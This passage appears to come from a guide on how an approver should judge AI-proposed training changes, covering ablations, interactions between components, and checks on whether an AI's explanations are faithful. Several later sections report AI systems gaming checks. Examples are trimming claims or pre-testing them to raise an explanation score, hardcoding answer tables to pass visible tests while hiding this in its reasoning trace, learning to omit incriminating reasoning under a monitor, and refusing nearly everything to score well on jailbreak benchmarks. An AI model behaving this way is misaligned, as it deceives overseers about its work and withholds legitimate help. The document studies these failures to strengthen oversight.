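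### Behaviours that the proposal doesn't mention

The new recipe could also make the model worse in ways that its benchmark doesn't measure. Zhao and colleagues found an extreme case in which replacing the usual attention calculation with Sigmoid Attention raised the model's loss by only 2.4% but lowered its average benchmark score by 16 points. Someone who looked only at the loss would have thought the change nearly harmless.

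Chen and colleagues checked for side effects with tests of general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following. They rejected a method if its 95% interval on any test lay entirely below that of the untrained model. All ten reported methods passed, but all ten scored lower on instruction-following, five of them by 9.5 to 12.0 points. That test had only 200 prompts, so each interval could extend about 7 points either side of the score, and a method failed only if its score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that the model's abilities are unchanged.

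An approver should therefore set the largest acceptable drop first and then ask for enough questions to detect it. The sample-size formula above also applies here. For a question that a model answers correctly 60% of the time, *σ*² is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Detecting a 3-point drop with 80% probability would take about 4,200 questions if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. It would take fewer if the models tended to fail on the same questions, as two versions of one model usually do.

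Some side effects directly raise the score that the system is optimizing. On two jailbreak benchmarks, a model can score well by refusing nearly everything. Chen and colleagues therefore used a separate check, which required models to comply with at least 58% of harmless requests. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6%. Without this check, the most harmful methods would have looked like the best ones, because the rejected methods achieved 80.1% of the possible improvement on one benchmark and 95.2% on the other, compared with 28.6% and 43.1% for the accepted methods.

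The approver can work out what to test from the proposed changes themselves, whether or not the write-up mentions a risk. For the invented recipe, the tests might include these:

- **Confidence on common words.** A loss term that penalises overconfidence could make the model too unsure of things it knows. The engineer can compare its confidence with its accuracy on common and rare words separately.
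- **Hedging and refusals.** The same loss term could make the finished model decline harmless questions or add needless caveats, so the comparison should include ordinary requests after post-training.
- **Text that the filter might remove.** A program that discards "low-quality" documents may also discard dialects, informal writing or smaller languages. The engineer can measure the loss on each kind of text, since an overall average could hide a large drop in one of them.
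- **Safety behaviour.** Changes to the loss or the data could affect deception, resistance to jailbreaks or other behaviour that the benchmark ignores. Fixed tests can cover the known problems, and an open-ended audit may find others.

The engineer should run these tests on several of the newly trained models from each recipe, because side effects can vary between seeds as much as the headline score does.

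## Removing the credited component to test the explanation

Suppose fresh runs confirm that the new recipe averages 62.5 points and the old one 61.0. The gain is real, but replication can't test the write-up's explanation that "the added loss term produces the gain by penalising overconfident predictions", because every run of the new recipe included all three changes.

A wrong explanation can do damage even when the gain is real. An engineer who credits the loss term might restore the old warm-up to simplify the recipe and lose most of the improvement without knowing why. The AI system that proposed the change may also read the explanation in its own notes later and spend its next hundred runs on loss terms.

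Researchers had this problem before AI systems wrote papers. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt criticized researchers for too often proposing many tweaks at once without proper ablations, even though sometimes only one tweak produced the improvement. They pointed out that peer review rewards technical novelty, whereas progress often comes from preparing data well or tuning settings extensively. The invented write-up fits this pattern, since it credits the only one of its three changes that looks like a new technique. Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledged that many papers contain good ablations, and that even late attempts to find the source of a gain can lead to new discoveries.

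### How to run the removals

An independent ablation starts from the full new recipe and takes out one part at a time. An engineer on the approver's side could do it like this:

1. List the parts by comparing the old code, settings and data with the new ones.
2. Decide what removing each part means. The invented recipe lengthens an existing warm-up, so removal means going back to the old length, not training without a warm-up. If the part is a layer of the network, taking it out also makes the network smaller, so a plain layer of the same size should replace it.
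3. Check that the part does anything at all. Train briefly with and without it on the same seed. If the losses match to the last digit, the program probably never uses it.
4. Remove one part and leave the others as they are.
5. Retune any setting that the removal has made unsuitable.
6. Give every recipe the same amount of compute.
7. Repeat each recipe over the same number of seeds, chosen in advance.

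Retuning matters most for the warm-up. A longer warm-up often lets training tolerate a higher learning rate, so the new recipe's learning rate may be too high for the old warm-up. If the engineer restores the old warm-up and changes nothing else, part of the drop may come from this mismatch. To make the comparison fair, the engineer can try several learning rates with the old warm-up and the same number with the full recipe. If a lower rate recovers the lost points, the recipe did not need the longer warm-up.

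The engineer also has to decide how to match compute. Removing the data filter puts the rejected documents back, so a recipe that goes through all its data once will train for longer. The engineer should stop both recipes after the same number of tokens. Removing the loss term makes each step slightly faster, and the engineer could reasonably use the saved time for extra steps. The recipes should get equal time if chips limit the planned training run, and equal data if data is the limit.

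Outsiders can rarely run this test on published work by AI research systems. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 runnable systems and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run.

### What the invented removals show

Suppose the engineer runs each recipe five times and gets these invented averages:

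| Recipe | Average score | Cost of the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Full new recipe | 62.5 | |
| Without the loss term | 62.4 | 0.1 |
| Without the longer warm-up | 61.3 | 1.2 |
| Without the data filter | 62.2 | 0.3 |

With the standard deviation of 0.8 points assumed earlier, each estimated drop in score from removing a component has a standard error of about 0.5, so the 95% margin is again about 1 point either way. The loss term might raise the score by as much as 1.1 points or lower it by as much as 0.9. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs, about 20 per recipe. If the estimate stayed at 0.1, the range would then be roughly −0.4 to 0.6.

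Five runs per recipe are still enough to cast doubt on the write-up. If the loss term produced the whole gain, removing it should lower the score by about 1.5 points, which is outside the range. The approver can therefore reject the sentence as written, unless another part compensated for the loss term's removal. The approver can't conclude that the loss term is useless, and shouldn't treat the difference between 0.1 and 0.3 as meaningful.

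The evidence for the warm-up is also weak. Removing it lowered performance by 1.2 points, which is just above the margin. Correcting for three comparisons, as Zhao and colleagues did for their 19, widens the margin to about 1.2 points, which makes the result borderline.

The choice claim can still be true if the mechanism claim fails, because the system may have picked the loss term to reduce overconfidence but been wrong about its effect.

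### Parts that cover for each other

Removing one part at a time can give a badly misleading picture when parts interact. Take a simpler invented recipe with only two parts, A and B, which together raise the score from 61.0 to 62.5. The two parts could combine in at least three ways:

| How the parts combine | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Cost of removing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 61.0 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 0 |
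| The effects add up | 61.0 | 61.75 | 61.75 | 62.5 | 0.75 |
| The gain needs both parts | 61.0 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 1.5 |

When either A or B is enough to produce the full gain, removing just one of them doesn't lower the score. An engineer who tested only these single removals would conclude that neither part matters, yet removing both would lose the whole 1.5 points. When the gain needs both parts, removing either one loses 1.5 points, so the two losses add up to twice the gain.

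One way to share out the credit is to add the parts in every possible order and average what each one contributes. Write *f* for the score of a recipe. A's share is then

½ [(*f*(A only) − *f*(neither)) + (*f*(both) − *f*(B only))].

When either part is enough, this is ½ (1.5 + 0) = 0.75 points, and B gets the same. Game theorists call this share the Shapley value. It is fair in that the shares always add up to the total and the order doesn't favour either part. But all three rows of the table give each part 0.75 points, although the right decision is different in each case. If either part is enough, the approver can drop the more expensive one. If the effects add up, dropping a part loses half the gain, and if the gain needs both, dropping a part loses all of it. The approver should therefore ask for the four scores as well as the shares.

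In the invented proposal, the gains lost by removing each of the three components separately add up to 1.6 points, close to the total gain of 1.5, so the effects appear to simply add up. But with five runs per recipe, the difference between those two figures has a margin of error of about 2 points, so there could still be a strong interaction. The loss term and the data filter could plausibly overlap. If the model learns its false confidence about rare words from garbled documents, filtering out those documents and penalising the confidence would fix the same fault.

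A direct test requires only one more recipe, with the longer warm-up but neither the loss term nor the filter. If the two parts act separately, removing both should lower the score by about 0.4 points, to 62.1. A much lower score would suggest that when only one part was removed, the other made up for its absence.

Running all eight combinations of the three changes gives the most complete answer. With five runs of each, the engineer has 40 runs, 20 with the loss term and 20 without. Comparing those two halves gives the loss term's average effect with a margin of about half a point. Every run also counts towards the comparisons for the warm-up and the filter. Getting the same margin by removing one part at a time would take 80 runs, 20 for each of four recipes. The average covers recipes with and without the other parts, so if the parts interact strongly, the approver should look at the individual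 combinations instead. The number of combinations doubles with each added part, so ten parts would give 1,024. For a large bundle, the engineer has to pick the pairs that seem likely to interact.

### Combinations missing from the table

Another common format starts from the baseline and adds parts in a single order. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Act As a Real Researcher*, use a mock example in a benchmark of 82 research tasks for AI agents. A baseline scores 61.2, adding module A raises it to 66.2, adding B to 67.2, and adding C to 67.7. The draft's intended conclusion is that A provides the largest gain. But A also went first. If A and B largely do the same job, B might have gained nearly as much in A's place, and the table gives a reader no way to find out. (The task itself asks the agent to check the draft against the settings and logs, since it may misreport what actually ran.)

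A harder task in the same benchmark has combinations missing. The mock paper has three parts, so there are eight possible configurations, and it reports accuracy for six of them:

| | C off | C on |
|---|---|---|
| **A off, B off** | 0.601 | 0.679 |
| **A on, B off** | 0.780 | 0.856 |
| **A off, B on** | missing | missing |
| **A on, B on** | 0.902 | 0.981 |

The mock paper concludes that A is the most critical part and that removing it lowers accuracy in all configurations. The figures support this when B is off, where A adds 0.179 without C and 0.177 with C. But the table is missing both configurations with B on and A off, including the most basic ablation, the full system without A. It therefore doesn't show what A adds when B is on.

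Suppose B alone scored 0.880. B would then add 0.279 to the bare network, more than A does, and removing A from the combination of A and B would lower the score by only 0.022. The mock paper's ranking would be reversed. More seeds wouldn't reveal this. Each reported figure is already a precise average over 25 seeds, but none of them is for B alone.

Comparing the write-up with the run record wouldn't reveal the omission either, because the agent receives 150 logs, exactly 25 for each of the six reported configurations. An auditor can notice the omission only by working out which runs ought to exist. The agent also has to judge whether it is cherry-picking, but an approver can avoid that question by asking someone to run the two missing configurations.

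Wang and colleagues designed the task because they think agents often accept reported results at face value. Their results give little evidence of how often agents catch this omission, because they publish pass rates only for the ten tasks on which 20 combinations of model and agent software differed most, and this one isn't among them. Scores on it must have been fairly similar, but they could have been high or low. Among related tasks, 80% of the combinations passed one about discovering interaction effects, but only 45% passed one about detecting inflated baselines.

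Agents can also miss faults that a person would see at a glance. In another task, a manuscript was based on fabricated data, and every result ended in the same digit. Only Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code noticed, and the same model missed it in a different agent program. The best combination of model and agent program passed 68.3% of the benchmark's tasks.

These pass rates probably understate what the agents understood, since the grading programs search for particular words. One agent refused an instruction to falsify a result and left the data alone, but failed because its refusal didn't contain an expected phrase. Newer models may also do better. But an approver can find missing combinations without an AI auditor, using a short program that lists all the combinations and checks off the ones that have runs.

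### Agents that run ablations themselves

Some research agents now use ablations to decide what to try next. *EvoCast* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves networks for forecasting time series, such as pedestrian counts or a steel plant's power use. The system tests a pool of existing networks on the task and keeps the best one as its baseline. An AI agent then identifies the mechanisms inside that network, and the system removes them one at a time. In one run, the mechanisms included a step that splits the series into seasonal and trend components and another that normalises the input.

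For each removal, the system subtracts the baseline's error from the error without the mechanism. If the error clearly rises, the system classifies the mechanism as essential, and later changes should preserve what it does. If the error clearly falls, the system classifies the mechanism as harmful or redundant, which makes it a good candidate for replacement. A small difference counts as "weak or uncertain". If the program crashes without the mechanism, the system records an engineering failure and draws no scientific conclusion.

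An approver could adopt these rules almost unchanged. The rule for small changes is sensible because if two mechanisms compensate for each other, removing either one would cause only a small change. The rule for crashes is also needed, since a crash after a part is removed isn't evidence that the part improves forecasts.

EvoCast also limits the agents to proposing changes and writing the code. Fixed programs control the data, training settings and scoring, and decide whether a new network replaces the old one. A change that does better in a single run but fails a test over several seeds doesn't count as an improvement. On three forecasting tasks, the final networks had mean squared errors 2.0%, 12.1% and 8.7% below those of the starting networks.

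Xu and colleagues then ablated EvoCast itself on the pedestrian task. The full system reduced the starting network's error by 0.0224, from 0.1850 to 0.1626.

| Removed from EvoCast | Final error | Increase over the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the dataset | 0.1735 | 0.0110 |
| Ablations of the baseline | 0.1735 | 0.0109 |
| Evidence given to the planning agent, including both of the above | 0.1733 | 0.0107 |
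| Limits on which files the agent may edit | 0.1850 | 0.0224 |
| Updates from earlier rounds | 0.1785 | 0.0159 |

The increases add up to 0.0709, more than three times the gain they are supposed to explain. Withholding both the dataset description and the baseline ablations, along with other evidence, also did no more harm than withholding either one, as expected when a gain needs both parts. It would therefore be a mistake to read the last column as a list of separate contributions.

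Luck could also explain much of it. The errors are averages over three seeds, but the seeds apply to the final network, and each version of EvoCast seems to have run its 20-round search only once. A second search might have found a better or worse network. For the same reason, the table is encouraging but limited evidence that ablations help an agent do research. Without them, EvoCast ended with a higher error and spent $1.47 on model calls instead of $0.78.

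An approver can't assume that every module in a network built this way still contributes. EvoCast's final network for the pedestrian task kept seven added modules, including a memory for daily and weekly patterns. Each module had to prove useful when it was added, but a later one may have made it redundant, much as Safdar and Saadeldin's feed-forward layer mattered far less once the rest of the network had improved. The approver should ask for tests that remove modules from the finished design.

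EvoCast's planning agent also writes a hypothesis for each change and specifies which result would support it, but EvoCast decides whether to accept the change based only on the error. If a module meant to remember weekly patterns lowers the error, that is good evidence that the module helps, but much weaker evidence that it helps by remembering weekly patterns.

### Batch normalization and its explanation

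An ablation can confirm that a part matters without confirming why. A well-known example is batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in *Batch Normalization* (2015). Neural networks usually train on small batches of examples. For each activation in a layer, the method subtracts the batch average and divides by the batch standard deviation, so values of 2, 4 and 6 become roughly −1.2, 0 and 1.2. The network then scales and shifts the results by two learned numbers, so it can still represent what it could before.

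With batch normalization, the best network for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, matched its earlier performance in 7% of the training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy explained the speedup in terms of internal covariate shift, which they defined as the change in the distribution of a network's activations that results from changes in its parameters during training. Each layer learns from the output of the layers before it, so as those layers change, its input keeps shifting and it has to adapt. On this account, batch normalization speeds up training because it keeps the inputs stable.

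Other researchers built on the method and also used its stated explanation to design new ones. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credits batch normalization with a significant jump in performance "by addressing internal covariate shift". It then proposes another way to reduce the shift, which doesn't need batch statistics and so also works with one example at a time.

Removing batch normalization couldn't have tested whether it helps by keeping inputs stable, because training would have slowed down whatever the source of the benefit. Santurkar and colleagues used a better test in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They kept batch normalization but made the inputs unstable.

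The experiment used three versions of VGG, an image-recognition network: one without batch normalization, one with it, and one with random noise added after each normalization layer. The noise shifted and stretched the activations, and its distribution changed at every training step, so each layer received severely unstable input. If batch normalization helped by stabilizing inputs, the noise should have eliminated the gain.

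The networks with batch normalization had similar or even worse internal covariate shift, but achieved better accuracy and loss. Adding the same amount of noise to the network without batch normalization stopped it from training. Santurkar and colleagues called their findings "hard to reconcile" with the idea that the gain comes from more stable inputs.

A defender of the original account could object that the noise isn't internal covariate shift as Ioffe and Szegedy defined it. Their definition covers changes caused by the network's own parameters, and random noise might disrupt training less than systematic drift in the earlier layers. This objection somewhat weakens the evidence from the noise experiment, but it doesn't explain why networks with batch normalization perform better when their internal covariate shift is no smaller.

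The network without batch normalization collapsed, so a narrower version of the stability account could still be true. Without normalization layers, noise from one layer adds to noise from the next. Each normalization layer recentres and rescales its input, which could stop that noise from growing. Batch normalization may therefore make a network robust to unstable activations, even if stabilizing them isn't what speeds up ordinary training. The experiment is good reason to doubt the original explanation, but it doesn't by itself establish another one.

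Engineers who used batch normalization between 2015 and 2018 got faster training whatever they believed about the cause. The mistaken explanation mattered more to researchers designing new methods to reduce internal covariate shift. Similarly, a doubtful explanation is no reason for an approver to refuse a change that replicates under the planned conditions, but it is a reason not to rely on that explanation to justify extending the change to new conditions.

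### Testing the reason given for the loss term

The logic of the noise experiment applies to any explanation with an intermediate step. In the invented write-up, the loss term is supposed to raise the score by reducing overconfidence about rare words. An ablation tests only whether the loss term raises the score. Even if a larger ablation found that it does, the engineer would still need to test whether reduced overconfidence is the reason.

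The simplest test, which needs no new training, is to compare confidence with accuracy on rare words in models trained with and without the loss term. If a model is right 60% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 80%, it is overconfident by 20 points. If that gap is the same with and without the loss term, the explanation is wrong. If the gap is smaller with the term, the explanation could still be right, but something else could have caused both the smaller gap and the higher score.

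The engineer can separate them by keeping the loss term but preventing its supposed effect, the approach Santurkar and colleagues took. For example, the engineer can apply the penalty only to common words. If the score still rises while the model stays as overconfident about rare words as before, the explanation is wrong. If the explanation is right, applying the penalty only to rare words should raise the score about as much as the full term did.

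The engineer can also lower the model's confidence without the loss term. Temperature scaling, a standard method, does this by dividing a finished model's internal scores by a fixed number before converting them to probabilities. This doesn't change which answer comes first, so if the benchmark counts correct answers and the model always gives its top choice, the score stays the same. Lower confidence alone therefore can't explain a higher score on such a benchmark. The loss term must also change which answers the model prefers, and the write-up doesn't explain how.

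An approver should also ask about more ordinary explanations. A new loss term changes the size of the updates during training, so it may act partly like a different learning rate. The engineer can check this by retuning the learning rate in the recipe without the term. If that recipe then performs as well as the one with the term, the improvement required only a better learning rate, not a penalty on confidence.

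These tests require more runs, and the approver won't always need them. For a model of the same size with similar data, it may be enough to know which parts contribute. The middle step matters more if the approver wants to use the loss term on a much larger model, or on text with more rare words, because the explanation is the only reason to expect a gain there. In either case, the sentence that credits the loss term shouldn't stay in the write-up. Given the invented figures, a defensible replacement would be: "The longer warm-up probably accounts for most of the gain, and five runs per recipe were too few to measure the effect of the loss term."

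## When the system can shape its reasons to pass the checks

The invented ablations exposed a doubtful explanation in a write-up that nobody had written to pass them. If a developer keeps only the proposing systems whose explanations survive ablation, trains a system on how often its explanations survive, or lets the system run the ablations before it writes, an explanation can reach the approver either because it is true or because it is the kind that passes.

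A system can select explanations that pass the checks without any intent to deceive. Suppose one false explanation in ten passes an ablation test. A system drafts ten false explanations of the same gain, tests them all and reports one that passed. If the tests' errors are independent, the chance that at least one explanation passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The approver sees only the reported explanation and its test result, and would put the risk of a false pass at 10%.

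### Training on the test

Training a model on a faithfulness test can improve its explanations, at least as that test measures them. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used a test similar to the hint experiment. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion when it had changed the model's answer, and for omitting it when it hadn't. They measured the correlation between the insertion's influence and its mention, which is zero for a model that always mentions the insertion or never does. In two models with 8 billion parameters, training raised the correlation from near zero to as high as 0.664, and it reached 0.691 on a set of questions not used in training.

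The improvement carried over poorly to other kinds of insertion. Training one model on random words also made it slightly more likely to disclose phrases that revealed the user's opinion, but training it on those phrases didn't help with random words. The other model showed no such transfer. A system trained to disclose the influences planted in a test may therefore still omit other kinds.

Cheah and colleagues checked whether the model gamed the reward by writing shorter explanations to avoid risky mentions, or by copying out the question so that every insertion appears, and report that neither explains the gains. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) warns of a problem that is harder to detect, in which a model learns to explain itself faithfully except where human raters would disapprove of the real reason. An approver might well dislike a reason such as "It had the best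 score of forty". More generally, training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can teach it to leave out the incriminating text while continuing the behaviour.

### A score for stated reasons

At Yonsei University, Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, tested what happens when an agent works towards a check on its own explanations. Their agent designs small prediction programs. It picks the features (the input columns the program may use), a type of model and the model's settings, and it writes down its reasons. The check is the Rationale Consistency Score, or RCS, which works in three steps:

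1. A program splits the written reasons into separate claims.
2. It negates each claim and retrains. If the agent called a feature important, the program removes that feature. For other claims, it swaps the type of model or changes a setting.
3. It averages the drops in performance, and counts a drop as zero if performance went up.

Write *Q*(*P*) for the performance of design *P*, *P*₍¬*C*₎ for the same design with claim *C* negated, and *k* for the number of claims. Then

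RCS(*P*) = (1/*k*) · Σ max(0, *Q*(*P*) − *Q*(*P*₍¬*C*₎)),

where the sum runs over all the claims.

Lee, Kim and Park's score tests mechanism claims, although they present it as a measure of faithfulness. An agent could pick a feature at random, find out afterwards that it mattered, and score well by citing it, even though the justification would be post hoc. It would score zero if it had picked the feature in the sincere but mistaken belief that it would help.

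Counting negative drops as zero also gives credit for noise. If removing a useless part changes the measured score only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, about half of such removals will appear to lower the score, and the average credit will be 0.2 points instead of zero. The version in the experiments ignores very small drops, but on the credit-scoring task the cut-off is less than a tenth of the score change from one test case, so a drop caused by a single changed prediction still counts.

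The average has a worse weakness, because the system controls how many claims go into it. In an invented write-up with four claims, removing the part credited in the first claim lowers performance by 1.2 points, and removing any of the parts credited in the other three has no effect, so the score is 1.2 / 4 = 0.3. If the system deletes those three claims, the score rises to 1.2, although the design hasn't changed.

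The rule rewards deleting true claims with small effects, as well as the three false ones. For example, two true claims worth 1.2 and 0.4 points average 0.8. Dropping the second raises the score to 1.2 but leaves the approver with a less complete explanation.

### Four failures and the pressure ratio

Lee, Kim and Park set out four ways in which such a check can fail and tested for each of them.

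| Failure | What goes wrong | How the researchers tested for it |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | Every drop is too small to count, or there are no claims to test, so the score is only a default value | They counted how often this happened |
| Too weak to matter | The score has so little weight in the search that the agent has no reason to game it | They calculated the pressure ratio |
| Fewer claims | The agent states fewer claims to raise the average | They raised the score's weight and counted the claims |
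| Querying first | The agent tries claims out on the check and keeps the ones that pass | They gave some agents access to the check before they committed to a design |

The search rewards each design with *Q* + *λ* · RCS, where *λ* is the weight of the explanation score. The pressure ratio is

*ρ* = (average of *λ* · RCS over the run) / (standard deviation of *Q* over the run).

If performance typically varies by 2 points between designs and the weighted explanation score averages 0.1 points, the ratio of explanation score to performance variation is 0.05, and the designs' ranking depends almost entirely on performance. The absence of gaming at that ratio is not evidence that the check is hard to game.

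In the researchers' earlier configuration, the ratio was between 0.007 and 0.089 on all six tasks. One cause was a rule that reduced the weight when a design performed poorly. On credit scoring, the settings specified a weight of 0.1, but the search applied 0.03 on average. If a developer claims to reward faithful explanations, an approver should ask what weight was applied and how often it changed a decision.

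The ratio is a rough guide because it uses the average size of the score instead of its variation. A check that gave every design the same high score would have a high ratio but no influence. The researchers also counted how often the explanation score changed which design a run selected. In the earlier configuration, it changed the selection in 5 of 18 runs, each time between equally accurate designs. At the two highest weights, it did so in 14 and 13 of 18 runs, and the selected design was up to 21 points less accurate.

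### What the agents did

The six tasks included credit scoring, predicting electricity prices and sorting product descriptions. One language model, Solar Pro 3, wrote all the designs, with three seeds per setting and usually 16 to 19 designs per run. Two of the settings happened to be identical, so the differences between them measure chance variation. The number of claims differed by up to 11.4%, and the explanation score on data held out of the search was between 0.61 and 2.71 times as high in one setting as in the other.

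The check gave a default score for lack of signal in at most 9.3% of cases on any task. The researchers increased the pressure by raising the weight until the ratio reached 63.7, but the lists of claims didn't get shorter. On credit scoring, for example, the agent still made 11 or 12 claims per design. A different search method with about twice as many designs gave the same result.

The agent was able to write shorter lists. When the researchers explained the scoring rule and asked for fewer claims, its lists shrank by 18% to 35% on four tasks and hardly changed on the other two.

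The lack of spontaneous gaming is weak reassurance. The feedback gave the agent its scores but not the number of claims, no run had more than 38 designs, and the search learned which types of design did well without changing the language model itself. Lee, Kim and Park call the result "largely structural". Reinforcement learning could reward a model for thousands of explanations and adjust its parameters each time, which would give the model far more opportunity to find the shortcut.

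Some agents could remove a feature and see the result up to four times before submitting each design. On four of the six tasks, these agents made fewer claims, and a larger share of their tested claims passed. Most of the changes were within chance variation. The exceptions were the drop from 25.6 to 14.8 claims on a synthetic task with 500 features and the rise in pass rate from 40% to 50% on credit scoring.

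On three tasks the held-out explanation score fell by about half or more, while on the other three it barely moved.

| Task | Held-out score without early access | Held-out score with early access |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | 0.034 | 0.016 |
| Product descriptions | 0.069 | 0.024 |
| Synthetic, 500 features | 0.188 | 0.095 |

Only the fall on credit scoring has confidence intervals that don't overlap, and it may be an artefact. The scoring program limits each drop to 0.02 for designs with ten features or fewer. All three winning credit designs with early access had eight features, so they could hardly have scored above 0.02 however good their reasons were. The winners without early access had 11 to 17 features, so the limit didn't apply to them. Two of the three winners on the synthetic task were also under the limit. The limit didn't affect the product descriptions, but their scores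 varied too much between seeds to be sure of a fall. The results fit the worry that early access leads to selected reasons, but they can't confirm it.

In another comparison, the researchers ran the search with and without the explanation score in its reward. On product descriptions, accuracy was lower with the score included (67.5% against 79.4%), and so was the held-out explanation score (0.056 against 0.163). They consider this their most direct evidence that such a check can backfire. But this task had the lowest pressure ratio of the six, 0.007, so the reward can hardly have steered the search. The difference may be due to chance, or to a separate rule that used the explanation score to choose between nearly equal designs at the end.

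### Safeguards and their costs

**Some tests should stay hidden.** *Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes a model rewarded for making faulty code pass a set of visible tests. The model often wrote a table of the expected answers, which passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. It almost never mentioned this in its trace. After changes to the training, the trace showed the trick, but the model still used it. For the invented explanation, a hidden test could be the ablation that applies the penalty only to common words. As with hidden benchmarks, the developer needs a new test whenever the system learns a result. The error rate of hidden tests is also unknown. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) reports that none of the studies it examined gave an upper limit on false approvals when the criteria were sealed and the tasks were withheld from the method's designers.

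**The system can commit to its reasons before testing.** In *Second-Order Problem Solving for Recursive Self-Improvement in Formal Verification* (2026), a language model records its hypothesis, the conditions it will hold fixed and the result it predicts before each test. A separate program runs the test on a copy of the work. A language model then compares the result with the prediction and gives a verdict of "supported under tested conditions", "contradicted" or "inconclusive".

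Making the system commit to its claims can do harm if it keeps the system from running ablations, since EvoCast did worse research without them. A developer could instead let the system run any ablations, log them, and then freeze the list of claims. An engineer would then test the frozen claims on new seeds, which means running the important ablations twice.

Claims should be reported separately, so that the approver sees how many the system made, how many somebody tested, and the drop for each tested claim. A different total wouldn't solve the problem. Adding up the drops, for instance, would reward a system for splitting claims. "The warm-up steadies early training" and "the warm-up permits a higher learning rate" would each earn 1.2 points from the same removal.

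The check is safer if the system doesn't control the list of claims. An engineer can compare the old and new recipes and require a claim for each difference, so the system in the invented example would have to account for the loss term, the warm-up and the filter even if it mentioned only one in its write-up. The number of ablations then grows with the number of changes, and some claims, such as "this recipe is easier to maintain", can't be cleanly negated in an ablation.

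**Another party should run the checks.** The system that proposes a change should have no more control over these tests than it would over a replication. Independent checks need people, chips and access to the code, and a developer short of engineers will be tempted to give the job to a second AI system.

### How independent a second AI checker is

A model that overlooks something in its work may overlook it again when it writes the check, as happened with Fable 5's completeness checker. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites related work by Bhardwaj and colleagues, in which one instance of a model handed work to another. In 90% of the cases where either instance failed, both did. Switching to a different model weakened the link between their failures, but switching only the vendor did not.

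Several different models can also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges pick the better of two answers and measured how strongly the judges' mistakes were correlated. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.206, which gives 10 / 2.85, or about 3.5.

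Stronger judges made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were more correlated. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among the frontier models tested, errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find higher correlation between models from the same developer, but it also found that more accurate models share more errors.

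Pairs of one frontier judge and one small open judge had a correlation of 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the independent information, from 1.88 to 3.83 judges' worth. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies on their own. Adding weak checkers that differ from the strong ones is therefore not enough to give an approver a better verdict.

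Shared errors matter less when the checkers' job is to find objections. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts made by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by that model in fresh sessions found 64 of the errors, while one such review and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85. The gain may have come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from using two different models, since the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4.

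The comparison may also have undercounted what Claude found, because the artefacts were in Korean, many of Claude's reviews were in English, and the program that matched findings to errors relied partly on Korean keywords. The other models raised 1,995 false alarms. Song attributed 187 of them to gaps in the models' knowledge, and most of those wrongly reported that a feature or tool didn't exist. A checker could likewise reject a real optimizer because it doesn't know the optimizer exists.

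*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports a more favourable result for combining models. On one benchmark with known flaws, Gemini 3.0 Flash identified 45.8% of them exactly, while five models together identified 83.3%, or 95.8% counting partial matches.

An approver can use several AI checkers to look for faults, because an engineer can test each objection and one valid objection is enough to reveal a problem. When the checkers agree that an explanation is sound, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes, because they may share mistakes. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring judges' accuracy and shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples. For training changes, these could be past proposals whose explanations have already been tested by ablation. If two checkers accept the same disproved explanations, the second adds little to the first.

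### Who chooses the experiments

A system can protect a weak explanation without changing any check, by running experiments that can't count against it. For example, it can rerun its full invented recipe with new seeds.

Guo (2026), in *MECHVAR*, describes a rule for choosing more informative experiments, along with a way to audit each choice. It starts from a list of possible explanations, each with a probability *p* and a predicted result *m* for every available experiment. The value of an experiment is

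Σ *p* · (*m* − *μ*)²,

where *μ* is the average prediction, weighted by probability. The rule picks the experiment on which the explanations disagree most. Suppose the loss term and the warm-up are equally likely to have produced the whole gain. For the rerun, both explanations predict 62.5, so its value is zero. For removing the loss term, one predicts 61.0 and the other 62.5, so the value is ½ · 0.75² + ½ · 0.75² = 0.56. The same calculation can be broken down by pairs of explanations, so an approver can see which ones an experiment was meant to separate.

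Guo tested the rule on a small image-recognition task with six possible causes of a model's performance, including planted shortcuts. One experiment chosen by the rule identified the true cause 88.7% of the time, compared with 82.9% for one chosen at random and 62.0% for the one with the highest expected benchmark score. A system trained to raise benchmark scores may choose experiments the last way, so its ablations could be less informative than random ones.

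These policies were fixed formulas, and Guo didn't test language-model agents. Karim and Keon's *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) tested such agents in a simulated laboratory with noisy measurements and a fixed budget. Three of five models used most of the budget to retest candidates they already favoured. On an artificial set of candidates, another model relied on single readings, and all five made a worse final pick than a simple script. The agents had no tools and no memory beyond the history in the prompt, so a full research system might do better. A well-chosen experiment helps only if the agent accepts the result. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports on an analysis in which agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of 619 scientific reasoning tasks.

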